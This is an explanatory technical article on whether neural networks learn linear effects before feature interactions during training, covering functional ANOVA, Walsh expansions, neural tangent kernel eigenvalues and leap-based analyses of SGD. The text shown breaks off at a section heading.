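# Do neural networks learn linear effects before feature interactions, and how can one test it?

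## What counts as a linear effect, an interaction and a learning order

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a list of inputs into an output. Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. Each step measures the error on some examples, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If each step uses a small random batch of examples, the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because the weights change during training, the network computes a different function at step 100 than at step 10,000. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a finished model is only the last snapshot of training, and that explaining why a behaviour emerged means studying the whole series.

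Many studies report that a neural network behaves much like a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) early in training, and that its output depends on inputs in combination only later. Whether this is true depends on what "linear", "in combination" and "later" mean, and researchers use all three terms loosely.

### Splitting a function into parts

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) makes the first two terms exact. It writes a function of several inputs as

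f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

with one component for every subset of the inputs. The constant f₀ is the average output. Each fᵢ is a main effect, the part that depends on one input alone. Everything after that is an interaction, which depends on two or more inputs jointly and which no sum of main effects can reproduce. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs it joins.

The formula alone does not determine the components uniquely. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which is the same function as −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), although the main effect of x₁ has the opposite sign. The usual remedy is to require every component to average to zero over each of its own inputs. If x₂ has mean zero, x₁(x₂ + 2) does not meet this requirement because its average over x₂ is 2x₁, which belongs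 in the main effect of x₁.

When the inputs are statistically independent, the components can be computed by averaging. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Hoeffding in 1948. The constant f₀ is the output averaged over all inputs. The main effect of x₁ is the average output with x₁ held fixed, minus f₀. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ is the average output with both held fixed, minus f₀ and both main effects. Higher-order interactions are defined in the same way. These components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) explains, and we can speak of the share of the variance that comes from interactions.

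An input's main effect can be curved, and its linear effect is the straight-line part of that main effect. For example, x₁² has no linear effect when x₁ is spread evenly around zero.

Theoretical work often assumes that the inputs are independent fair coin flips, coded +1 and −1. The decomposition is then a polynomial. Because xᵢ² always equals 1, no input needs a power above one, and each component is a number times a product of distinct inputs. These products form the Walsh basis, also called the Fourier or Fourier-Walsh basis. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that every function of these inputs has exactly one expansion of this kind. The coefficient of a product is the average of the function times that product, and the function's variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Every main effect is linear, because an input with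 two values gives only two points, and a line fits any two points.

In the function y = x₁ + x₂x₃, both coefficients are 1, so the variance is 2. The averages of y times x₂ and y times x₃ are both zero, so the best linear fit is x₁ alone, which explains half the variance. A linear model can't do better than that, even with more data. More generally, Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, prove that a product of two or more such inputs has zero correlation with every linear function.

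To define a learning order, we first measure how much of each component the network has recovered at each checkpoint. A component's recovery is its coefficient in the Walsh expansion of the network's function, divided by its coefficient in the target. For the same target as above, if the network at step 500 computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂x₃, recovery is 90% for the linear effect and 10% for the interaction. A component's half-time is the step at which its recovery first reaches one half, and the learning order is the order of the components' half-times.

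The loss curve alone doesn't show whether the network learned the linear effect or the interaction first. With squared error, the loss equals the sum of the squared gaps between the network's coefficients and the target's, so it falls from 2 to 1 whether the network learns only x₁ or only x₂x₃. A plateau at 1 suggests only that the network learned in stages.

Gradient descent does not impose an order by itself either. Suppose a plain regression receives all eight products of x₁, x₂ and x₃ as columns, and gradient descent fits its coefficients by minimizing the average squared error. Each step then reduces every coefficient's remaining distance to its final value by the same fraction, so all half-times are equal. An order in a real network must come from something else, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the data.

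### How the coding of inputs moves the line

Now let z₁ and z₂ be fair bits with values 0 and 1, and let y = z₁z₂, the logical AND. The formula is a bare product and looks like pure interaction. It is mostly linear. Substituting z = (1 + x)/2 gives

y = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂.

The three coefficients after the constant are equal, so the linear effects carry two thirds of the variance and the interaction one third. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same split by writing AND as two linear terms plus a multiple of XOR ("one or the other but not both"), and shows that OR contains the same XOR interaction with the opposite sign. A regression on z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ would return coefficients of 0, 0 and 1, which, taken at face value, would suggest that AND has no linear part to learn early. Because most of AND's variance is in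 fact linear, finding that a linear model matches a network early in training on AND is very weak evidence that networks learn linear effects first.

The same problem arises with continuous inputs. Lengerich and colleagues point out that adding constants to the inputs of a product changes how the formula divides a function between main effects and an interaction. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no separate terms for the main effects.

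In these cases only the formula changes. The ANOVA shares of AND are two thirds and one third under either coding of the bits. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) codes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, which flips some signs but leaves every share unchanged.

Changing the data distribution does alter the shares. If each bit equals 1 with probability p, the linear share of AND is 2p/(1 + p), which is 18% at p = 0.1 and 95% at p = 0.9. Lengerich and colleagues therefore argue that effects are meaningful only with a stated data distribution.

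Whether an effect counts as linear also depends on which variables are inputs. If the network has a fourth input x₄ that always equals x₂x₃, the target x₁ + x₂x₃ can be written as x₁ + x₄, which is linear. The decomposition is then no longer unique, because both forms give the same value on every example that occurs.

Even rotating the inputs can turn an interaction into main effects. For independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction. If u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are also independent, the same function becomes (u² − v²)/2, which has two curved main effects and no interaction. Such a rotation leaves the linear part of a function linear, but it can change whether the rest counts as curved main effects or interactions. For images, where single pixels are only one possible set of coordinates, comparing linear effects with everything else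 is therefore more robust than comparing main effects with interactions.

Real inputs are also rarely independent. Ferrere and colleagues explain that when inputs are dependent, a component is still orthogonal to any function of only some of its own inputs, but it may correlate with components built on other inputs, in which case the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each component. They construct an explicit basis for dependent inputs that are continuous, lie in a box, and have a density bounded above and below by positive constants.

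Dependence between inputs can change how much of the variance a linear fit explains, even when the formula for the target stays the same. Let x₂ and x₃ be fair and independent, and let x₁ agree with x₂x₃ on 90% of examples. The best linear fit to y = x₁ + x₂x₃ is then 1.8x₁, which explains 90% of the variance, compared with 50% when all three inputs are independent. A network that tracks this linear fit for most of its training might have a strong bias toward linear functions, or it might just be fitting data in which a linear function explains most of the variance.

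### Five claims under one name

The pattern is usually called "simplicity bias". Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, note that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". Researchers use the label for at least five claims about timing, and each claim puts a product of two inputs at a different place in the learning order.

| Claim | What "simple" measures | Where x₁x₂ falls |
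|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier explains early accuracy | Agreement with a linear decision rule | Three of four ±1 cases right, with no linear effect present |
| Low-degree terms come first | Number of inputs multiplied together | After every single input |
| Low-order data statistics come first | Means, then covariances, then higher moments | Needs covariances; the class means are equal |
| Low frequencies come first | How slowly the output varies | Simple, for continuous inputs: a smooth surface |
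| Functions needing few hidden units come first | Units required to compute the function | Simple, for ±1 inputs: two units are enough |

The linear-classifier claim comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), who compared networks with linear classifiers during training in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They claim that the predictions agree, but state that the network's own decision boundary may be very complex at that stage. A linear classifier applies a threshold to a weighted sum, and the threshold creates interactions. For example, the majority vote of three ±1 inputs is the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so a linear classifier can compute it exactly. But O'Donnell and Tan expand that vote as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, and the third-order interaction accounts for a quarter of its variance. A network could therefore satisfy the linear-classifier claim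 perfectly while learning a third-order interaction along with the linear effects.

The claim about degree is the closest to "linear effects before interactions". Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, analyse it for independent inputs, including ±1 inputs, where the components are Walsh products. In their account, the network first fits the terms of lowest degree, and the time before it learns each later term depends on how many new inputs that term adds. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) treats a preference for low-degree Walsh terms as a special case of a much broader idea.

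Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, shifted attention from the function a network learns to the statistics of the data it uses. Their clearest example is a perceptron, a single neuron that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The direction of the boundary depends at first on the class means alone, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics as well. The perceptron therefore uses more information about the data as it trains, but its decision rule is always linear. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes the same point about this model. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that their claim is related to the idea that networks learn increasingly complex functions, but that neither directly implies the other.

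People merge a term's degree with the order of the input statistics because the two rise together when the inputs are fair, independent ±1 variables and the two labels are equally common. In that setting, the Walsh coefficient of a product of inputs is half the difference between the product's averages in the two classes, so a term of degree k shows up as a class difference in a statistic of order k. In other settings, degree and order are only loosely related.

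Spectral bias, the claim that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, is largely separate from the claim that they learn main effects before interactions. In the main synthetic experiment of *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019), the target is a sum of ten sine waves of one input, with 5 to 50 cycles over the unit interval. Every wave is a main effect, so the target contains no interactions. None of the waves is close to linear either, since a straight line explains only about 2% of the variance of the slowest one. On continuous inputs, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction but varies slowly. A network could learn it well before a fast wave in x₁, which would fit spectral bias but contradict "main effects first". The two claims are more closely related on ±1 inputs, where a product of many inputs changes sign whenever any one of them does, so its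 degree acts as a kind of frequency. Biderman and colleagues also distinguish spectral bias, which concerns the learned function, from the claim about data statistics, which concerns the distribution of the inputs.

Counting hidden units gives another ranking. A single ReLU unit can output max(0, x₁ + x₂), which on ±1 inputs is twice the AND of the pair. That one unit produces two linear effects and an interaction together, with no difference in half-time. The function |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₀| on continuous inputs has no interactions, but a network with one hidden layer needs at least ten units to compute it, one for each kink.

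### Learning order and final preference

All five claims are about when a network learns something during training. "Simplicity bias" can also mean a tendency for training to end with a simpler function when several would fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines the term in this second sense, but its example is that transformers learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. That order of learning does not establish that training tends to end with the simpler function.

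A learning order and a final preference can occur separately. A network trained on x₁ + x₂x₃ may recover the linear effect early and the interaction later. It then shows a learning order but no final preference, because it ends up with both. Suppose instead that the label equals both x₁ and x₂x₃ on every training example. If the trained network depends on x₁ alone, it shows a final preference. It shows no order between the two, because it never recovered the interaction, which therefore has no half-time.

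The feature a network prefers at the end of training also depends on the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe the hypothesis and the bits needed to describe the data given that hypothesis. A complex feature that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example gives a shorter total description only beyond 10,000 examples. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved between features along the same path as an optimal compressor. Each point on that path is a separate network fully trained on a different amount of data, whereas a learning order is measured across the checkpoints of one run. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) describes simplicity bias as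 visible across both dataset size and training time. The perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues does progress similarly across both, but agreement in one toy problem doesn't justify inferring one progression from the other in general.

Das and colleagues also consider the untrained network. Random weights already make some functions more likely than others, often simple ones, and training may keep or erase that bias. In their image experiments, the initial weight scale clearly affected final accuracy under SGD with a low learning rate, while the Adam optimizer largely removed this effect. A preference in the trained network may therefore have existed before training.

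The distinction matters for generalization, meaning performance on new examples. A network with enough weights can fit its training data with functions that fail on new examples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that SGD avoids these functions because it finds a simple classifier early and keeps it while fitting the remaining examples. An early linear phase would not help generalization if later training overwrote what was learned, so learning order alone cannot explain why networks generalize.

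Learning linear effects first can also harm a network by leading it to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Biderman and colleagues cite language models that scored well on standard inference tests by relying on patterns of syntax, but failed on controlled examples that broke those patterns. Suppose the true rule is x₂x₃, and x₁ is an incidental marker that agrees with it 90% of the time. A network that learns linear effects first will reach 90% accuracy using the marker alone, and only the remaining tenth of the examples will push it toward the rule. If it stops there and the marker later becomes uninformative, accuracy drops to chance. Testing checkpoints during training would reveal the problem early enough to change the data. But a shortcut can also be an interaction between inputs. If the true rule is a weighted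 sum in that case, learning linear effects first would help the network.

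## Theory for networks with fixed features

The plain regression on products of inputs gives every component the same half-time, but most networks don't. The simplest explanation comes from networks whose hidden features stay fixed, so that training only changes how the network combines them. We can calculate each component's half-time in such a network before training starts.

### How a kernel sets the speed of each component

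When gradient descent corrects an error on one training example, v, it also changes the output on any other input u, because all inputs share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(u, v) = ∇f(u)·∇f(v), measures how strongly a correction at v changes the output at u. The gradient ∇f(u) lists how much the output at u would change with each weight, and ∇f(v) does the same for v.

The NTK normally changes during training. If a network is very wide and its weights have a suitable scale, however, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the kernel hardly changes. The output is then close to

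f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights and θ for the current ones. This formula is linear in the weights but not in the inputs. The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of x, and they can contain products of inputs. "A wide network trains like a linear model" is therefore a different claim from "a network first learns a linear function of its inputs".

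Now let the network start with output zero and train on unlimited data with squared error, in very small steps. If f* is the target, the output at u changes at the rate

df(u)/dt = average over v of K(u, v)·[f*(v) − f(v)].

An eigenfunction of the kernel is a function φ that this averaging only rescales: the average of K(u, v)φ(v) is λφ(u), and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the remaining error has the shape of an eigenfunction, training shrinks it without changing its shape. Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients c, and let a(t) be the network's coefficient on one of them. Then

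da/dt = λ(c − a), so a(t) = c(1 − e^(−λt)).

The same steps work for any fixed kernel. *Topological Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026), for example, uses them for signals defined on the edges of a geometric structure.

Dividing by c gives the recovery, 1 − e^(−λt), which reaches one half at a half-time of ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The half-time doesn't depend on c or on the other components of the target. For example, components with coefficients 0.1 and 10 reach half of their true size at the same time if they have the same eigenvalue.

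In practice, gradient descent takes finite steps. In the corresponding formula from *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019), each step multiplies the remaining error on a component by 1 − 2αλ, where α is the learning rate. As long as the steps are small, a higher learning rate shortens all half-times by about the same factor and does not change their order.

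### A pair that takes 50 times as long

Take 100 fair, independent ±1 inputs (d = 100) and the kernel

K(u, v) = u·v/d + (u·v/d)².

Its eigenfunctions are products of inputs, so each one is a component in the Walsh expansion. The first term of the kernel is a sum of uᵢvᵢ/d over the inputs, which gives every linear effect the eigenvalue 1/d = 0.01. Expanding the square in the second term gives

(u·v)² = d + 2 Σ uᵢuⱼvᵢvⱼ,

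with the sum running over all pairs. After division by d², every pair has the eigenvalue 2/d² = 0.0002. The half-time is therefore about 69 for a linear effect and about 3,466 for a pair, which is 50 times as long. When the network has recovered 95% of a linear effect, it has recovered 6% of a pair.

The kernel as a whole hardly favours linear effects, since its 100 linear eigenvalues add up to 1 and its 4,950 pair eigenvalues add up to 0.99. The network learns each pairwise interaction slowly because nearly the same total is divided among many more eigenvalues.

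Yang and Salman extend this to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, in the limit of infinite width. On ±1 inputs, the kernel of such a network is a function Φ of u·v/d. Yang and Salman prove that every product of inputs is an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue depends only on how many inputs it multiplies. When d is large, the eigenvalue for a product of k inputs is close to the k-th derivative of Φ at zero, divided by dᵏ. In the example above, Φ(c) = c + c² has first and second derivatives 1 and 2 at zero, which gives the same eigenvalues as before, 1/d and 2/d². Whenever both derivatives are nonzero, pairs are learned more slowly than linear effects by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With ten inputs instead of 100, the 50-fold gap in the example shrinks to 5-fold.

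The guarantee is much weaker for a fixed number of inputs. Yang and Salman prove that eigenvalues never increase along the even orders (0, 2, 4, …) or along the odd orders (1, 3, 5, …), but their theorem does not compare odd orders with even ones, so it doesn't establish that networks learn linear effects before pairwise interactions. The eigenvalues also don't have to fall at all. Yang and Salman describe a 32-layer network with seven inputs, large initial weights and the S-shaped activation function erf, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. When only the last layer is trained, all the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel are equal, so a product of all seven inputs would take no longer to learn than a single input.

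### How the order reverses

Multiplying some inputs by a constant before they enter the network can reverse the order. The target remains the same function of the bits, with the same decomposition, but the kernel changes. If we multiply x₂ and x₃ by a, the eigenvalue of x₂x₃ becomes 2a⁴/d², while that of x₁ stays at 1/d. The network then learns x₂x₃ faster than x₁ once a⁴ exceeds d/2 = 50, or a ≈ 2.7. Setting a = 3 gives the following half-times.

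| Component | Eigenvalue, original inputs | Half-time | Eigenvalue, x₂ and x₃ tripled | Half-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01 | 69 | 0.01 | 69 |
| x₂ | 0.01 | 69 | 0.09 | 8 |
| x₂x₃ | 0.0002 | 3,466 | 0.0162 | 43 |

The network still learns the interaction after the linear effects of its two inputs, and this order would reverse only at a ≈ 7. But a target such as x₁ + x₂x₃ has no linear effect of x₂ or x₃, so a network with this kernel would learn the interaction before the linear effect of x₁. Dividing x₁ by more than about 7 would have the same result.

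Inputs in real data often differ in scale by much more than this. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for the eigenvalues of kernels that do not change when the inputs are rotated, such as those of fully connected networks. The eigenvalue of a polynomial term is a coefficient that depends on the term's degree, multiplied by the variance of each direction in the term, counted as many times as the direction appears. The directions are the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated axes along which it varies. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula in limiting cases with Gaussian data and find that it also fits several kernels on image datasets, though less well on simple tabular data. By this formula, a product of two high-variance directions in an image can have a larger eigenvalue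 than a linear effect along a low-variance direction.

The formula also shows that a term's eigenvalue depends on its degree and the variance of its inputs, with no separate penalty for combining inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with equal variance, the curved main effect x₁² (minus its mean) has the same eigenvalue as the interaction x₁x₂. Fixed-feature theory therefore gives some support to the claim that networks learn linear effects first, but none to the claim that they learn main effects before interactions.

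Symmetry can prevent a network from learning a component. If the activation is even (it gives the same value for z and −z, as |z| and z² do) and the units have no bias (a constant added to the weighted sum), then changing the sign of every input leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever the weights are. A linear effect does change sign, so its coefficient in the network is always zero. Trained on x₁ + x₂x₃, such a network can learn the interaction but not the linear effect. This is true whether or not the features are fixed, and for any width or amount of training.

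A network with an odd activation, such as erf, and no bias terms has the opposite limitation. Its output changes sign when all the inputs do, so it can learn x₁ but never x₂x₃. An experimenter who saw only x₁ appear might conclude that the network was biased towards linear functions, when it can't represent x₂x₃ at all.

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias computes a linear function plus an even function, because max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. On ±1 inputs, it can therefore learn products of two or four inputs but not of three. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, prove the equivalent result for inputs on a sphere, where all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are missing. They also trained only the output weights of such a network, with 2,000 hidden units, on 51 points from cos(3θ).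 It fitted the points but did badly between them. Adding a bias restores the missing frequencies.

### Recovery and loss can give different answers

A component with a smaller eigenvalue is recovered more slowly, but it may still account for most of the early fall in loss if its coefficient is large enough. With squared error, a component with eigenvalue λ and coefficient c contributes c²e^(−2λt) to the loss at time t, so its contribution initially falls at a rate of 2λc². Its half-time does not depend on c.

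With the kernel from the 50-fold example and the target x₁ + 10x₂x₃, learning the linear effect initially lowers the loss at a rate of 0.02, and learning the interaction lowers it at a rate of 0.04. By time 69 the network computes about 0.5x₁ + 0.14x₂x₃, so it has recovered half of the linear effect and 1.4% of the interaction. Learning the interaction has lowered the loss by 2.7, compared with only 0.75 for the linear effect, even though x₁ accounts for 93% of the variance of the network's output.

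Comparing the network's output with a linear model would therefore suggest an early linear phase, while comparing how much each component had reduced the loss would suggest an interaction phase. In this example, the interaction dominates the initial fall in loss once its coefficient is more than about 7 times that of the linear effect, but it dominates the initial output only once its coefficient is more than 50 times as large.

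### How the amount of data limits the order

With a limited training set, some components may never be recovered. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) analyses fixed kernels on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With unlimited data, the model is close to the best polynomial of degree j at times between dʲ and dʲ⁺¹, so it passes through the best linear fit, then the best quadratic fit, and so on. If the number of training examples is between dˢ and dˢ⁺¹, the sequence stops at degree s.

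Ghosh and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero once training time far exceeds n, while the function on new examples stays close to the best polynomial of degree s. The result holds in the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, a model trained on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs would match every training label, including any contribution from an interaction, and still predict new examples as the best linear fit would. The interaction would have no half-time because there would be too little data to learn it.

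For high orders, the shortage of data is practically permanent. Yang and Salman estimate that 576 inputs give about 5 × 10¹¹ eigenfunctions of order five alone, while ImageNet, one of the largest public image datasets, has about 1.5 × 10⁷ images.

### A proof that early training is linear

The fixed-kernel results require extreme width or special input distributions. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) relaxed both requirements in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They proved that, early in training, a network with one hidden layer makes almost the same predictions as a linear model trained alongside it at the same learning rate.

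The theorem assumes that the inputs have mean zero and an average variance of 1, that no direction has a variance that grows with the number of inputs d, and that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails. The labels only need to be bounded. The number of examples must be at least of order d^(1+α), for some small constant α, and so must the width if only the first layer is trained. If both layers are trained, the width must be at least of order d^(2+α). The theorem covers most common activation functions. The network's initial output is zero, because Hu and colleagues start it with pairs of identical hidden units whose output weights cancel.

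Under these conditions, the average squared difference between the network and the linear model is at most of order d to some negative power for about d·log d/η steps, where η is the learning rate. As in the 50-fold example, this is because two random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so u·v/d is small (typically about 0.1 when d = 100) and its square is much smaller. The constant and linear terms therefore dominate the kernel's Taylor expansion in u·v/d. The guaranteed period is longer than the order d/η steps needed to learn linear effects, but shorter than the order d²/η steps needed to learn pairs. If the data also has substantial variance in every direction, the linear model essentially reaches its optimum within that period.

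The limit on variance rules out reversing the order by rescaling the inputs. For a pair to be learned before x₁ in that example, the variance of its two inputs must exceed √(d/2), which grows with d.

The theorem describes what the network does not learn early in training. Because it allows almost any labels, it also applies when the target is x₂x₃ alone. The best linear model is then zero, and the network stays close to zero throughout the period the theorem covers. The theorem also covers the activation |z|, for which the linear model's coefficient on the inputs is exactly zero. With this activation, the linear model is a constant if only the first layer trains.

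When training also updates the second layer, the comparison model generally needs one nonlinear feature, which depends on the length of the input vector. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a target that included this length, and a purely linear model tracked the network much less closely than the model with the extra feature did. Squared length is a sum of curved main effects, so the early network can contain more than linear effects, but not interactions like x₂x₃. On ±1 inputs the length is constant, so the feature adds nothing.

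Their experiments suggest that the agreement holds beyond the conditions of the proof. They trained a network with 256 hidden units on 50 Gaussian inputs, with labels given by the sign of a smaller network's output. The proof requires a width of roughly d² = 2,500, where d is the number of inputs, so this network was much narrower. Its training and test losses were still indistinguishable from those of the linear model for about 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving while the network continued to improve. When they varied the number of inputs from 4 to 128, the discrepancy between the network and the linear model shrank as the number of inputs grew.

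Hu and colleagues also trained two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional (built from small filters that slide across the image), to tell cats from horses in images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They split the remaining error on test images into the part that a linear function of the pixels could fit and the part that it could not. For about 1,000 steps, both networks matched the linear model closely and made almost no progress on the nonlinear part. This is stronger evidence than matching accuracy would be, because the split measures the nonlinear part directly. However, that part includes curved effects of single pixels as well as interactions, so the split doesn't isolate interactions. They also chose a small learning rate to make the early phase easier to see, and on full-size images the convolutional network diverged from the linear model sooner.

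### Spectral bias is the same argument applied to frequencies

The usual explanation of spectral bias starts from the same equation, with waves as the eigenfunctions. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the error shrinks faster along eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, which correspond to lower frequencies.

For inputs on a circle, Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and found that they fall as 1/k² for frequency k. The time to learn a wave should therefore grow as k². They measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15, including in networks with five and ten hidden layers, so the prediction also held for much deeper networks than the derivation covers. Rahaman and colleagues gave the waves in their synthetic target different amplitudes, from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to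 1 for the highest. The network still learned the low frequencies first, as expected if half-times don't depend on coefficients.

These results don't show that networks learn interactions late. On the unit circle, where x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ, the wave cos 2θ equals 2x₁² − 1, a curved main effect, and sin 2θ equals 2x₁x₂, an interaction. Both have frequency 2 and the same eigenvalue, so a fixed-feature network learns them at the same speed.

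The kernel argument may not explain all of spectral bias either. *Spectral methods* (2026) calls the argument an analytical explanation "for certain situations". *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same low-to-high order under quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of curvature to choose their steps. With a fixed kernel and squared error, an exact Newton step would fit all components at once, so differences in eigenvalue alone don't account for an order there.

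### What fixed features leave out

At practical widths, the NTK usually changes a lot during training, as Hu and colleagues note. When the features change, the eigenvalues change too, and the size of a component in the target can start to affect how fast the network learns it. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) analyses a simplified model with a kernel that changes during training, and finds conditions under which the eigenvalues of strong components often grow much faster than those of weak ones. A large interaction might then catch up with a small linear effect, which cannot happen with fixed features.

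Karkada and colleagues tested how closely networks that do change their features follow the predicted order. They trained networks with two hidden layers on polynomial targets and recorded how long each took to reach a low error. Training time was proportional to 1/√λ, whereas networks close to the fixed-feature regime followed the expected 1/λ. The initial kernel therefore still predicted which polynomials were slow to learn, but the differences in training time were smaller. A 50-fold difference in eigenvalue would mean about a 7-fold difference in training time.

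But each of those networks learned a single polynomial, so the experiment could not test whether learning one component speeds up another. With fixed features and squared error, learning one component never speeds up another, because each follows its own equation. For example, the half-time of x₁x₂ is the same whether or not the target also contains x₁. In a network that learns its features, however, fitting x₁ first can make x₁x₂ much easier to learn.

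## Theory for networks that learn their features

How much learning one term helps a network learn later ones depends on the inputs the terms share. Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap, which counts the new inputs a network must discover at once.

### Counting new inputs

When a target's terms are products of fair ±1 inputs, its leap is found by ordering the terms and counting how many inputs each one contains that no earlier term did. The leap is the largest of these counts, under the ordering that makes the largest count as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one input, while x₁ + x₂x₃ has leap 2. Adding a term can lower the leap. For instance, adding x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ lowers it from 4 to 2.

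The idea began with staircase functions, in which each term adds one input to a single earlier term. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) explains that merged staircases let a term combine inputs from several earlier terms, and that the leap then allows more than one new input per step.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD, which draws a fresh example at every step, needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps to learn a target that depends on only a few of its d inputs. The estimate leaves out constants and powers of log d. For 100 inputs, it gives the following step counts.

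| Target | Leap | Steps of online SGD | Examples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ = 1,000,000 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d = 100 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d = 100 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 |

The extra terms cut the training time by a factor of 10,000 for a network that learns its features, but they don't help a fixed kernel, because only the highest degree matters there.

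With Gaussian inputs, the leap counts a repeated input each time it appears, so the curved main effect x₁² − 1 has leap 2, the same as the interaction x₁x₂. Like the kernel eigenvalues, the leap ranks linear effects first but does not rank curved main effects ahead of interactions.

### Why the first gradient finds low-degree terms

Consider one hidden unit σ(w·x) whose d weights all start at about 1/√d. If the target is y = x₁x₂…xₖ and the network's output is near zero, gradient descent shifts each weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of y·σ′(w·x)·xᵢ.

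For i = 1, the product y·x₁ equals x₂…xₖ, because x₁² = 1. The average is therefore the correlation between x₂…xₖ and σ′(w·x), which is roughly w₂w₃…wₖ, or d^(−(k−1)/2) in size. For an input outside the target, the product has k + 1 inputs, so the average is smaller by a factor of d. With 100 inputs, the signal on a relevant weight is about 1 for a linear effect, 0.1 for a pair and 0.01 for a product of three.

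If the target contains x₁ as well as x₁x₂, the linear effect first pushes w₁ up to order 1. The signal to w₂ from x₁x₂ is proportional to w₁, so this signal grows from 0.1 to about 1, which is as strong as the signal from a linear effect. Learning one term therefore makes any term that contains its inputs easier to learn.

The noise then determines the step count. Each step of online SGD uses one random example, and after T steps of size s, the noise in each weight has built up to about s√T. This noise has to stay below the initial weight of 1/√d, or it will obscure the signal, so s can be at most about 1/√(dT).

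- For a linear effect, the weight grows at a constant rate s and reaches order 1 when sT ≈ 1. With the largest allowed s, that takes T ≈ d steps.
- For a pair, both weights grow in proportion to their own size, which is exponential growth. Going from 1/√d to 1 takes sT ≈ ½ ln d, so T is about d multiplied by (½ ln d)².
- For three or more inputs, growth is so slow at the start that sT has to reach about d^(k/2 − 1), which gives T ≈ d^(k−1).

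Abbe and colleagues give a fuller version of this heuristic before their proof. The noise alone means that learning a linear effect takes at least about d steps, and the network can also find a pair in that many steps, up to logarithmic factors.

### The simulation, the theorem and the conjecture

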